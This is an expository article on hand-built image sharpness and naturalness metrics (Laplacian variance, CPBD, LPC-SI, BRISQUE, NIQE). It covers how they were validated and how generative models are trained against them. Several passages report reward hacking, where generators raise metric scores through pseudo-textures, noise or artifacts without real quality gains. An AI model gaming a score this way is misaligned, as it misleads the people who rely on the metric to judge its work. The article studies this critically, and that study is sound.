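# Hand-built perceptual quality metrics as optimization targets for generative models

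## What quality metrics are and how generators come to optimize them

An image quality metric is a procedure that takes a picture and returns a number meant to predict how good people would find the picture. Engineers use these metrics to compare cameras, compression settings and image-processing software without calling in a panel of viewers each time. Similar metrics exist for video and recorded speech.

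A quality metric can be used to measure existing images or as an optimization target for the system that makes them. In measurement, the images were made for reasons unrelated to the score, and the score has no effect on how they look. When the metric is a target, developers train or tune the system, or select among its outputs, to raise the score, and the images change in whatever way raises it. Researchers validated the familiar metrics for measurement. They collected human ratings of photographs, many of them deliberately blurred, compressed or made noisy, and checked that scores and ratings put the photographs in roughly the same order. Developers of generative models have since used the same metrics as targets, which this kind of check never covered.

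### Kinds of metric

The human ratings are usually mean opinion scores (MOS). Each viewer or listener rates an item on a fixed scale, and the item's MOS is the average of these ratings.

A full-reference metric compares an image with a clean original. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. LPIPS and DISTS, two newer metrics, compare features that a neural network extracts from both images. A no-reference metric scores an image without an original, and it is often the only option. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents* that a pristine original is hard or impossible to find for many real images. An image that a model generates from a text prompt has no original.

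Metrics also differ in how their features are chosen. People design the features of a hand-built metric, even if a small regression then maps them to a score. The two best-known no-reference examples, BRISQUE and NIQE, use natural scene statistics, which are regularities that undistorted photographs share. As *Preference-Guided Debiasing for No-Reference Enhancement Image Quality Assessment* (2026) explains, BRISQUE learns the mapping from these statistics to quality, while NIQE needs no human ratings and measures how far an image departs from a model of pristine photographs, so a lower NIQE is better. A learned quality model, such as MUSIQ or MANIQA, is a neural network that is trained on human ratings or preferences and learns its own features. CLIP-IQA can be grouped with these models for most purposes, though it uses a general network that matches images with captions.

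### The generators

A super-resolution network takes a small image and produces a larger, more detailed one. Many large images would shrink to the same small one, so the network has to invent the missing detail. Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues (2025) write in *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors* that a network trained only to minimize pixel error in effect averages over all the plausible answers, which produces a blurry image. Networks that restore blurred, noisy or heavily compressed images have the same problem.

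A generative adversarial network (GAN) avoids the blur by adding a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the generator's images from real photographs while the generator learns to make the two harder to tell apart. Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues observe that one can regard the discriminator as a no-reference metric specialized in the flaws of one particular generator. The discriminator keeps learning, so a trick that works on it now may fail a thousand steps later, whereas a trick that works on a fixed, off-the-shelf metric such as NIQE or MUSIQ keeps working.

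Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Their developers mix noise into training images in growing amounts and train a network to estimate it. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, or in a single step in some recent versions. For restoration, the model also receives the damaged image as a guide, and it can add skin texture or foliage that the damaged image no longer contains.

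Invented detail rarely matches the lost original pixel for pixel, so PSNR penalizes it even when viewers like it. Developers therefore had reason to look for a target closer to human judgment. In an early attempt, *Learned Perceptual Image Enhancement* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2017) added a no-reference model of raters' aesthetic preferences to the training loss for tone mapping and haze removal, and reported significantly better results.

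### Four routes from score to target

The mildest route is selection, or producing several outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. *4KAgent* (Zuo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this at every step of restoring an image. To remove noise, for example, the system runs the image through every denoising tool it has. It scores each result with a human-preference model plus a weighted sum of four no-reference metrics, including NIQE, and passes the highest-scoring result to the next step. If that result scores below a threshold, the system backs up and tries a different kind of repair.

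Developers can select settings in the same way. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at NTIRE, a workshop on image restoration. One team blended the outputs of two existing networks without any training and chose the blending weight, 0.04, based on PSNR on a validation set.

Selection leaves little freedom, because the score only picks among images that something else has made. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved how little for the case where one draws n outputs from a single generator and keeps the best. They measured the shift away from the generator's normal behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard gauge of the difference between two probability distributions, and showed that it is at most

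$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 16 that comes to 1.84, and for n = 1,000 to only 5.91. Their formula for the selected distribution also implies that picking the best of n makes any given output at most n times as likely as before. If a generator produces some unusual high-scoring image once in a million tries, best-of-16 will return it at most sixteen times in a million. The proof is for language models, but Beirami and colleagues cite a later extension that covers diffusion models.

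Gradient descent has no such cap. It needs a differentiable metric, one for which calculus can determine how to change each pixel to raise the score. A developer can apply those changes directly to the image. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Second Challenge on Real-World Face Restoration at NTIRE 2026*, describe a team, YuFans, that took the output of an existing restorer and adjusted its pixels in ten small steps to raise its CLIP-IQA score, with penalties for roughness and for straying from the starting image. The entry had the highest CLIP-IQA score in the field. On held-out metrics, meaning those not used in the optimization, it ranked first on MUSIQ but eighth of ten on Q-Align, another learned quality model. Gong and colleagues list no scores for the same restorer without the ten steps, so its output may already have scored poorly on Q-Align before the optimization.

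More often, the metric becomes part of the training loss, and its gradient passes through the pixels to the weights of the network that generated them. The network then learns to apply whatever raises the score to every image. The winners of the super-resolution challenge, SamsungAICamera, added losses for LPIPS, DISTS, CLIP-IQA, MANIQA, MUSIQ and NIQE late in training. They had to replace NIQE with a differentiable approximation because the software library's version was unstable when gradients passed through it.

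How much freedom gradient descent has depends heavily on what it is allowed to change. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and the gradient gives a direction for all of them at once. When Zhang, Li and colleagues maximized the score of a leading no-reference model over raw pixels, texture and colour became distorted and the image ended up looking worse than at the start. Adding a penalty for departing from the starting image did not make the picture better, even at the best setting. Letting the optimizer adjust only the noise from which a diffusion model builds the picture did help, because every candidate then had to come out of the diffusion model. Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues got structured artifacts when they fine-tuned a super-resolution network on MUSIQ without constraints, and removed them by training only a small low-rank addition to the weights (a technique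 called LoRA).

Reinforcement learning does without derivatives. The model generates images, the metric scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Since the method needs only the number, it works with any metric, including hand-built ones whose sorting and thresholds leave no useful gradient. Xu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Restoration Models via Difficulty-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with IQA Reward*, spell out the procedure for diffusion models. Each denoising step counts as an action, which the model takes on the basis of the current noisy image, the damaged input and the step number. The reward r becomes an "advantage",

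$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \mu_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where the mean μ and variance σ² come from recent rewards and ε is a small constant. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in future and a negative one less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far each update can go. Their reward is a learned quality model. They had also tried the distance to the clean original and found it no help, which they put down to the fact that ordinary training had already minimized that distance. Other developers mix the two sorts of signal: *Enhancing Blind Face Restoration through Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a human-preference reward with CLIP-IQA and the full-reference LPIPS.

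At first, reinforcement learning resembles selection, because it can only reinforce outputs the model already produces occasionally. But each round of updates builds on the last. Practitioners often limit the resulting drift with a penalty equal to a weight β times the KL divergence from the original model. Beirami and colleagues give the solution to the penalized problem, which multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the output's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. With a large β, the model barely changes. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring outputs, however rare they were originally.

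MiPlusCV, the team that won the face-restoration challenge, used CLIP-IQA, MANIQA and MUSIQ as rewards in the final stage of training. It beat the runner-up by 0.26 points, and MANIQA alone accounts for 0.25 of that lead. The ranking used a formula and an identity check but no human raters, so it doesn't show whether viewers would have seen a gap of that size.

A leaderboard, finally, makes the score a target for people. The perceptual track of the super-resolution challenge ranks entries by

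$$(1-\text{LPIPS}) + (1-\text{DISTS}) + \text{CLIP-IQA} + \text{MANIQA} + \frac{\text{MUSIQ}}{100} + \max\left(0, \frac{10-\text{NIQE}}{10}\right).$$

The scores for first and second place differed by 0.019, which is how much a 0.19 change in NIQE shifts the score. *The First Challenge on Mobile Real-World Image Super-Resolution at NTIRE 2026* (2026) uses the same score but multiplies 2^Score by Speedup^0.2, so one extra point of measured quality offsets running 32 times slower.

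Some entrants respond by training on the metrics themselves. VEPG, the runner-up in super-resolution, trained on five of the six in the formula. IK-LAB, which came 23rd, said that not using such losses was one reason it did poorly. The rules of the face challenge explicitly call it fair to use no-reference metrics in training and testing.

This route allows the most freedom of the four. Competitors may change the architecture, the data, the loss and the post-processing, and they may use any of the other three routes. During development, Chen and colleagues' server also returned scores immediately for every upload. The only limits are those the organizers think to add. In the face challenge, a face-recognition network checked that the person in the restored image still matched the person in the input. One entry failed this check on 82 of 450 images. The rules allowed ten failures, so the entry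 received no rank, although its quality score would have placed it fifth.

### Goodhart's law and metric exploitation

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, apply the name to cases where people use a metric to improve a system until further optimization is ineffective or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it does damage. They proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between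 measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that optimization can push a system outside the range in which measure and goal were correlated, often with little warning.

In image generation, the failure takes the form of metric exploitation, where the score rises without a matching rise in human-judged quality. People often call this reward hacking when the score is used as a reward. It can happen unintentionally. The HONORAICamera team, which placed third in the perceptual track of the super-resolution challenge, added a loss to raise its CLIP-IQA score. The team reported that this loss may introduce pseudo-textures and high-frequency artifacts, and that textures look more natural without it.

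Some of the best-documented cases of exploitation involve full-reference metrics for video and speech. In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained a network to an excellent score on PESQ, a hand-built full-reference speech metric, but listeners rated its output below the unprocessed noisy recordings. Such cases are relevant to no-reference image metrics partly because both kinds of metric are built in a similar way. Designers choose features and check the score against ratings of certain distortions, but how the score behaves on untested distortions remains unknown.

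The other reason is that a full-reference metric gives its top score to a perfect copy of the clean original, so at least one top-scoring output is correct. If an optimizer can exploit a metric with this safeguard, a no-reference metric, which has no original to compare with, should be easier to exploit. Outputs can even score higher on a no-reference metric than the real images do. One of the networks that Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues fine-tuned on MUSIQ averaged 72.7, against 69.6 for the best available versions of the target images.

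A loophole in one metric may not exist in another. For example, a trick that depends on how a metric aligns a recording with its original can't work on a metric that doesn't use the original. But de Oliveira and colleagues cite concurrent work that found similar behaviour in DNSMOS, a speech metric that doesn't use the original.

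## How sharpness metrics work and how they were tested

A sharpness metric is a no-reference metric that estimates how blurred an image looks. Engineers built many of the simplest ones for autofocus, where a camera takes several pictures of one scene at different lens positions and keeps the sharpest. Researchers still use them this way. In *Discovery of spontaneous mesoscopic strain waves in nematic domains* (2025), physicists smoothed each image to reduce noise, then used Laplacian variance (explained below) to help pick the sharpest image from each X-ray microscope scan. They checked by eye that the method worked.

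Autofocus is an easy case for sharpness metrics because the scene stays the same and only the focus changes. Ranking a generator's outputs is harder because the pictures may differ in content and the generator can add fine detail that has nothing to do with focus.

### Gradients and the Laplacian

In a sharp image, an edge goes from dark to light within a pixel or two, while blur spreads the change over many pixels. The simplest metrics therefore measure differences between nearby pixels. Gradient metrics use first differences, such as the change in brightness from one pixel to the next. The Laplacian is a second difference, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) gives the usual formula,

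$$\nabla^2 I(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} I_k - 4I(x,y),$$

where I(x,y) is the brightness of a pixel and I₁ to I₄ are the brightnesses of the pixels directly above, below, left and right of it. The result is zero where brightness is constant or changes at a steady rate, and large where it changes abruptly. Laplacian variance is the variance of these values over the whole image,

$$S(I) = \mathrm{Var}(\nabla^2 I) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\Omega}\left(\nabla^2 I(x,y)-\mu\right)^2,$$

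where |Ω| is the number of pixels and μ is the mean of the Laplacian values.

A vertical edge shows why blur lowers this number. Suppose brightness jumps by h from one pixel to the next. The Laplacian is then h on the dark side and −h on the bright side, so each row of the edge adds 2h² to the sum of squares. If blur spreads the jump evenly over four steps, the Laplacian is only h/4 at one end of the ramp and −h/4 at the other, and each row adds a sixteenth as much.

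But the contribution also grows with the square of h, and every extra edge adds its own contribution. A sharp photograph of a misty hillside can therefore easily score below a blurred photograph of gravel. *Edges Before Embeddings* (2026) still calls Laplacian variance the canonical no-reference blur score, but faults it for depending on the scene and confusing blur with a lack of texture. The score also depends on image size. *Visual Distortion Detection in UGC Images Using Large Multimodal Models* (2026), which uses the metric to filter image regions, converts it to a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. A score of 1 corresponds to a variance of 12,000 for a 640-by-640 image and a lower variance for larger images.

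A more elaborate gradient method comes from Zhu and Milanfar (2009), in *A No-Reference Sharpness Metric Sensitive to Blur and Noise*. They divide the image into small square windows, find the dominant direction of the gradients in each window and compute the gradient strength s₁ along it. Blur lowers s₁. Random noise raises it, and they worked out by how much. In a window of N by N pixels, noise with standard deviation σ changes the strength to approximately

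$$\hat{s}_1 \approx \sqrt{s_1^2 + \xi N^2\sigma^2},$$

where ξ is a constant that depends on how one computes the gradient (1/2 for simple differences). Since s₁ and σ enter the formula in the same way, the strength alone can't separate a crisp edge from grain. Their remedy, the H-metric, divides by the noise level:

$$H = \frac{\hat{s}_1}{\epsilon + \sigma^2},$$

with ε a small constant. H falls when an image becomes blurrier and also when it becomes noisier. The price is that someone has to know σ or estimate it from the image. H still depends on content, too. When Zhu and Milanfar compressed three photographs to the same bit rate, a detailed picture of buildings scored higher than one of a lighthouse, and a butterfly against a blurry background always came last. Their later Q-metric also takes account of the gradient strength at right angles to the dominant direction.

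### Edge width and just-noticeable blur

Another family of metrics measures the width of edges in pixels. *Perceptual-Based Locally Adaptive Noise and Blur Detection* (Zhu, 2016) describes the basic procedure. An edge detector marks the edge pixels. From each one, the algorithm searches along the row in both directions for the nearest peak or trough in brightness, and the distance between these two points is the width of the edge.

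Viewers notice the same width more readily on some edges than on others. Ferzli and Karam defined just-noticeable blur (JNB) as the smallest amount of blur that people perceive around an edge of a given contrast. In the version that Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues (2024) use in *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation*, the just-noticeable width is 5 pixels at low contrast and 3 pixels at high contrast. The probability that a viewer notices blur on an edge e of width w is then

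$$P(e) = 1 - \exp\left(-\left|\frac{w(e)}{w_{\mathrm{JNB}}(e)}\right|^{\beta}\right), \qquad \beta = 3.6.$$

By this formula, viewers have a 63% probability of noticing blur on an edge exactly as wide as the just-noticeable width. For a 3-pixel edge, the probability is 63% at high contrast but about 15% at low contrast.

The JNB metric pools the edges by probability summation, which assumes that people notice blur in a region if they notice it on at least one edge, and that detection on one edge is independent of detection on the others. The probabilities of missing the blur on each edge are multiplied, so the terms (w/w_JNB)^β in their exponents add. An edge twice as wide adds about 12 times as much, so a few very blurred edges can make up most of the total. *JNBM*, the web page for Ferzli and Karam's software, says that the metric can compare blur between images with different content and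 that earlier metrics could not.

Narvekar and Karam kept the formula for P but changed the pooling. Their metric is the cumulative probability of blur detection (CPBD), which *Blind Motion Deblurring with Pixel-Wise Kernel Estimation via Kernel Prediction Networks* (2023) writes as

$$\mathrm{CPBD} = \sum_{P_{\mathrm{blur}}=0}^{P_{\mathrm{JNB}}} P(P_{\mathrm{blur}}), \qquad P_{\mathrm{JNB}} = 0.63.$$

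Here P(P_blur) is the share of edges with a given probability of visible blur. A CPBD of 0.8 means that on 80% of the edges, the probability that a viewer notices blur is at most 63%. In effect, CPBD is the share of edges no wider than the just-noticeable width. Narrowing an edge that is already within that width doesn't change the score, and neither does blurring one that already exceeds it.

Unlike Laplacian variance, edge width has the advantage of not changing when an image's contrast is multiplied, because the peaks and troughs stay where they were. Higher contrast may even lower CPBD, because some edges then have to meet the stricter 3-pixel limit. But edge-based metrics get drastically worse on images without edges, according to *No-Reference Perceptual Blur Model Based on Inherent Sharpness* (Ryu and Sohn, 2014). The edge detector also needs a threshold, and Dohmen and colleagues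 note that it has to change with the range of pixel values.

### Spectrum and phase

An image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, from broad shading to fine detail. In photographs, the energy of these patterns usually falls with frequency in a regular way, and blur makes it fall faster. The spectral and spatial sharpness measure, S3, estimates how steeply the energy falls in each block of the image. It also computes the block's total variation, a sum of the brightness differences between adjacent pixels. It adjusts both numbers for human perception and combines them in a weighted geometric mean. The result is a map of local sharpness, which users can reduce to a single score.

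S3 is slow, taking 142.5 seconds on a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image when Hassen, Wang and Salama (2013) timed it in *Image Sharpness Assessment Based on Local Phase Coherence*. CPBD took 11.3 seconds and their own metric, LPC-SI, took 4.4. They also point out that spectra differ considerably between photographs, in both shape and how fast they fall.

LPC-SI is based on local phase coherence. It applies filters that respond to small wave patterns at three scales and eight orientations. Each response has a strength and a phase, which indicates where in the wave's cycle the filter's position falls. Near a perfectly sharp edge or line, the phases at different scales follow a simple rule:

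$$\Phi(s,p) \approx \frac{\omega_c\,(p-x_0)}{s} + \frac{k\pi}{2}.$$

Here s is the scale, p the position of the filter, x₀ the position of the edge and ω_c the filter's central frequency, while k is a whole number that depends on the kind of edge or line. Blur disrupts this pattern. To measure how well it holds, Hassen and colleagues use scales of 1, 3/2 and 2 and compute

$$S_{\mathrm{LPC}} = \cos(\Phi_1 - 3\Phi_2 + 2\Phi_3).$$

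The weights 1, −3 and 2 sum to zero, so the term containing k cancels. Divided by their scales, they become 1, −2 and 1, which also sum to zero, so the distance to the edge cancels too. The algorithm can therefore compute a value near 1 beside a sharp edge without needing the edge's exact position or whether it goes from dark to light. Multiplying the contrast does not change the phases, so it should have little effect on the score.

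The last step is to reduce the map to one number. People tend to judge an image's sharpness by its sharpest region, so a picture with an out-of-focus background still counts as sharp. Hassen and colleagues therefore rank all locations by coherence and give them exponentially decreasing weights. With the setting they chose, the weights fall so steeply that in a photograph of 512 by 768 pixels, the top 118 or so of the 393,216 pixels carry about 95% of the weight. This is reasonable if the same blur covers the whole image, because the sharpest edges then show how strong the blur is. But a generated portrait with a few crisp eyelashes could score well despite smeared skin.

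### The tests on blurred photographs

Hassen and colleagues compared LPC-SI with five other sharpness metrics and two general-purpose ones, including BRISQUE. They used blurred photographs from four public databases: 145 from LIVE, 100 from TID2008, 150 from CSIQ and 20 from IVC. The databases' creators had blurred 29, 25, 30 and 4 clean photographs respectively, each at four or five strengths, and asked viewers to rate the results. The table shows the rank correlation between scores and ratings for the sharpness metrics, with PSNR for comparison. A value of 1 means the metric ranks the images in the same order as the viewers.

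| Metric | LIVE (145 images) | TID2008 (100) | CSIQ (150) | IVC (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-metric | 0.715 | 0.511 | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Q-metric | 0.555 | 0.329 | 0.653 | 0.934 |
| JNB | 0.782 | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.674 |
| CPBD | 0.927 | 0.842 | 0.879 | 0.774 |
| S3 | 0.952 | 0.842 | 0.906 | 0.869 |
| LPC-SI | 0.950 | 0.843 | 0.893 | 0.920 |
| PSNR (full-reference) | 0.869 | 0.870 | 0.929 | 0.811 |

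S3 and LPC-SI did best overall, and the difference between them was not statistically significant on any of the four sets. CPBD beat JNB on all four. Ryu and Sohn separately compared CPBD and JNB on six databases, which also included motion blur, JPEG 2000 compression and denoised images. CPBD had a higher linear correlation with ratings than JNB on five of the six. The exception, A57, contributed only 30 images made from three photographs.

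The IVC column also deserves little weight, because it rests on only 20 images, all made from four photographs. A metric that happens to suit those four scenes will score well. The Q-metric has the lowest correlation in the table on the three larger sets, at 0.329 on TID2008, but the highest on IVC, at 0.934. With so few images, a few swapped ranks can change a correlation a lot. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.91 around CPBD's 0.774, and even that is too narrow because it treats the images as independent.

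PSNR beat JNB on all four sets and CPBD on three, though it had the advantage of being computed against the original images. PSNR also penalizes invented detail even when viewers like it, and these tests did not reveal that weakness. A metric can evidently do well on blurred photographs and still have serious faults on other kinds of image.

Hassen and colleagues also found that LPC-SI saturated at both ends of the scale. Among both the best and the worst images, it gave similar scores to pictures that viewers rated differently. The effect was clearest on LIVE and CSIQ, and CPBD and S3 also showed it on CSIQ. They suggested that slight distortion hardly affects sharpness, while beyond some level of blur there is no sharpness left to lose. CPBD may also saturate at the low end because of its pooling rule, since the score can't fall any further once every edge is too wide. Hassen and colleagues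 concluded that sharpness alone may not be enough to judge even blurred images, and suggested combining it with a measure of naturalness. Saturation at the upper end matters more for generators, since their outputs are often already sharp.

Differences in image content also made the metrics less reliable. Hassen and colleagues report on their project page that all eight metrics steadily tracked increasing blur in a single photograph, but that the relationship was much less consistent between photographs. They show a pair in which the more heavily blurred picture has a much higher mean opinion score. Ryu and Sohn tested the effect of content directly by asking 15 people to rate the sharpness of six cropped photographs, three with simple content and three with complex content, each shown unblurred and at five levels of blur. Within each group, images with more high-frequency energy looked sharper,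 but a simple image and a complex one with the same amount of it did not look equally sharp.

### Noise, halos and invented texture

The 415 images in the comparison by Hassen and colleagues differed mainly in blur and in what they depicted. Blur removes fine detail, so a metric can do well on such images just by measuring how much fine detail there is, whatever its source. A broader test was possible, because TID2008 contains 1,700 distorted images with 17 kinds of distortion, including two kinds of added noise, but leaving out the noisy images made sense for a study of blur. Some designers also limited their claims to blurred images. Narvekar and Karam, for example, say in *CPBD* that their metric outperforms others on Gaussian-blurred and JPEG 2000-compressed images. The later metric in *Encoding Visual Sensitivity by MaxPol Convolution Filters for Image Sharpness Assessment* (2018) is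 meant for both natural and synthetic blur.

Tests of this kind can miss how much noise raises the variance of the Laplacian. Suppose independent random noise with standard deviation s is added to every pixel. The centre pixel, with a weight of −4, contributes 16s² to the variance of the Laplacian, and the four neighbours, each with a weight of 1, contribute another 4s². The noise therefore adds 20s² to the variance the picture already had. If s is 5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the increase is 500. (These numbers are a worked example, not published measurements.)

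Raising the contrast by half instead multiplies every brightness difference by 1.5 and the Laplacian variance by 2.25. A photograph that starts with a variance of 400 reaches 900 either way, though neither change improves its focus.

Halos have a similar effect. Strong sharpening often leaves a dark fringe on the dark side of an edge and a bright fringe on the bright side. If each fringe is one pixel wide and a tenth as strong as the edge itself, the edge's contribution to the score rises by 70%, from 2h² to 3.4h², although the edge is no narrower.

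*A Fractional Variational Approach to Spectral Filtering Using the Fourier Transform* (2025) reports that adding Gaussian noise drastically raised a gradient-based sharpness score, because the abrupt variations imitated edges and details. *Focus measure*, a web page that accompanies a survey by Pertuz, Puig and Garcia, describes the Laplacian as more sensitive to noise than the gradient. This is consistent with the Laplacian kernel. Relative to what a one-pixel step edge contributes, noise counts five times as much in Laplacian variance as in the energy of simple centred gradients. Zhu and Karam (2014) warn that sharpness metrics typically fail in the presence of noise and may even rise with it.

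Noise can raise sharpness scores for different reasons in different families of metrics. With edge width, a random bump next to an edge can create a false peak, so the search stops early and the edge seems narrower than it is. With S3, white noise adds energy at high frequencies, which makes the spectrum fall more slowly, and it also increases total variation, so both parts of the metric should go up. LPC-SI may be an exception. Its score fell when Hassen and colleagues added increasing noise to a photograph of sailing boats, but they tried this on only one image and say that the effect of noise on perceived sharpness probably depends on the content and needs more research.

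Invented texture is harder to guard against than noise. The H-metric can correct for grain because the level of random noise can be estimated. But a generator that draws plausible but false pores or leaves produces narrow, high-contrast edges, which these formulas can't distinguish from real ones. In autofocus, high Laplacian variance indicates good focus, but *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* uses it as one of its measures of over-optimized detail, artifacts and noise in image generators tuned by reinforcement learning.

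## How naturalness metrics work and how they were tested

Sharpness metrics measure how much fine detail an image has, but they have no standard for how much it should have. Naturalness metrics get their standard from natural scene statistics, the statistical regularities of natural images. Blur, noise and compression disturb these regularities, so a metric can estimate the damage from the size of the disturbance. In principle, its designers don't have to list the possible kinds of damage in advance.

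*No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain* (Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik, 2012) counts as "natural" any picture taken by an optical camera in visible light and not artificially processed on a computer afterwards. This includes a snapshot of a car park but excludes a generated picture of a forest. On a generator's output, a naturalness metric measures only how closely the output's statistics resemble those of photographs.

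### BRISQUE's 36 features

The paper by Mittal and colleagues introduced BRISQUE, which ignores colour and works on brightness alone. It starts by removing local differences in brightness and contrast. For the pixel in row i and column j, it computes

$$\hat{I}(i,j)=\frac{I(i,j)-\mu(i,j)}{\sigma(i,j)+C},\qquad C=1,$$

where I is the pixel's brightness, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of brightness in a 7-by-7 window around it, with more weight on the pixels near the centre. The constant C keeps the division stable in places like a clear sky, where σ is close to zero. A coefficient of 2 means that the pixel is about two local standard deviations brighter than its surroundings.

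Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and the normalization removes much of this dependence. It also resembles a process in early human vision, in which strong contrast nearby weakens the response to a detail. Ruderman observed in 1994 that the coefficients of natural images approximately follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Mittal and colleagues show one photograph whose coefficients follow the curve closely and one artificial picture whose coefficients do not.

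BRISQUE next measures the shape of this distribution. Distorted images depart from the bell curve in different ways, so the metric fits a more flexible curve, the generalized Gaussian:

$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta\,\Gamma(1/\alpha)}\exp\left(-\left(\frac{|x|}{\beta}\right)^{\alpha}\right).$$

Here α sets the shape, β sets the width, and the gamma function Γ only makes the probabilities sum to one. An α of 2 gives the ordinary bell curve, and an α of 1 gives the Laplacian distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Blur makes the coefficients look more Laplacian, and white noise thins the tails. The fit yields two features, the shape α and the variance.

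A histogram of single coefficients contains no information about which pixels lie next to each other. BRISQUE therefore also multiplies each coefficient by its neighbour in four directions:

$$\begin{aligned}
H&=\hat{I}(i,j)\,\hat{I}(i,j+1), & V&=\hat{I}(i,j)\,\hat{I}(i+1,j),\\
D_1&=\hat{I}(i,j)\,\hat{I}(i+1,j+1), & D_2&=\hat{I}(i,j)\,\hat{I}(i+1,j-1).
\end{aligned}$$

A product is positive if both pixels are brighter than their surroundings or both are darker, and negative if one is brighter and the other darker. Positive products are more common where detail extends over more than one pixel. Independent noise weakens this tendency because it brightens or darkens each pixel regardless of its neighbour. For each direction, BRISQUE fits an asymmetric generalized Gaussian, with separate widths on the negative and positive sides, and records its shape, mean, left variance and right variance.

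Four numbers for each of four directions make 16 features, and the two from the single coefficients bring the total to 18. BRISQUE computes the same 18 on a copy of the image at half the width and height, for a total of 36. Mittal and colleagues found that further scales added little.

The last stage is a support vector regression, a standard statistical method that can fit curved relationships. It is trained on rated images to turn the 36 features into a quality score, and it is the only part of BRISQUE that uses human ratings. In the LIVE test described below, the products alone reached a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ratings, almost as high as the 0.94 for all 36 features together. The features from single coefficients reached 0.83.

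### The original tests of BRISQUE

The full LIVE database has 779 distorted versions of its 29 photographs, covering five types of distortion: JPEG compression, JPEG 2000 compression, white noise, Gaussian blur, and simulated errors from sending a compressed image over a fading wireless channel. Mittal and colleagues trained the regression on 80% of the database and tested it on the other 20%. No scene appeared in both parts, so the regression couldn't do well by recognizing scenes. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits and took the median result.

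BRISQUE's median rank correlation was 0.9395, ranging from 0.877 on the wireless errors to 0.979 on white noise. PSNR reached 0.864, and SSIM, a full-reference metric that compares local structure, reached 0.913. Only SSIM's multi-scale version, MS-SSIM, did better than BRISQUE, at 0.954.

Mittal and colleagues also report that BRISQUE's lead over PSNR and SSIM was statistically significant. Their test treated the results from 1,000 splits as independent, although every split reshuffled the same 29 scenes, so the lead looks more certain than it is. Each split also tested the metric on only about six scenes.

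They then trained BRISQUE on all of LIVE and tested it on TID2008, where it reached 0.896, compared with 0.870 for PSNR and 0.902 for SSIM. But they tested only the four of TID2008's 17 distortion types that BRISQUE had been trained on, and they left out the one reference picture that was not a natural image. The test therefore covered 384 of the 1,700 images (24 photographs, each with four types of distortion at four strengths). Even on these images, PSNR did better than BRISQUE on noise (0.918 against 0.829) and blur (0.934 against 0.881).

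Mittal and colleagues conclude that BRISQUE's performance does not depend on the database. Their test supports a narrower claim, because it used new photographs and raters but no new kinds of damage. Elsewhere, they say more carefully that BRISQUE can replace metrics like SSIM "to the extent distortions can be trained on".

The same paper contains an early use of the features for tuning. BM3D, a denoising program, takes an image's noise level as an input, but Mittal and colleagues got better results from a suitably chosen false level than from the true one. They denoised 1,000 training images at many settings, noted which setting gave the highest MS-SSIM for each, and trained a regression to predict that setting from BRISQUE's features. On 2,000 other images, the predicted settings gave higher MS-SSIM than BM3D's default at nearly every noise level. The tuning target was MS-SSIM rather than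 BRISQUE's own score, and because MS-SSIM was also used to evaluate the results, the experiment doesn't establish that viewers would have preferred the images made with the predicted settings.

### NIQE and IL-NIQE

BRISQUE's regression ties it to the distortions that people rated. In *Blind Image Quality Assessment without Training on Human Opinion Scores*, Mittal, Soundararajan and colleagues tried to do without ratings. They computed BRISQUE's features on small patches of undistorted photographs and sorted the patches into 1,000 groups. They scored a new image by comparing how often its patches fell into each group with how often the photographs' patches did. The rank correlation on LIVE was 0.81, against 0.88 for PSNR, and they suspected that the sorting threw away useful information.

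NIQE, which three of the same researchers published in 2013, skips the sorting. *RIQE* (Mattiussi, 2026) gives the published settings. NIQE's designers cut 125 photographs into patches of 96 by 96 pixels and kept the patches whose local contrast exceeded 75% of the highest in the same photograph. They computed the 36 features for each patch and fitted a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in 36 dimensions, to the results. The Gaussian is completely defined by its mean vector ν₁ and its covariance matrix Σ₁, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together.

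To score an image, NIQE computes the same features on its patches, this time without discarding the low-contrast ones, and obtains a second mean ν₂ and covariance Σ₂. The score is the distance between the two models:

$$D=\sqrt{(\nu_1-\nu_2)^{\top}\left(\frac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}\right)^{-1}(\nu_1-\nu_2)}.$$

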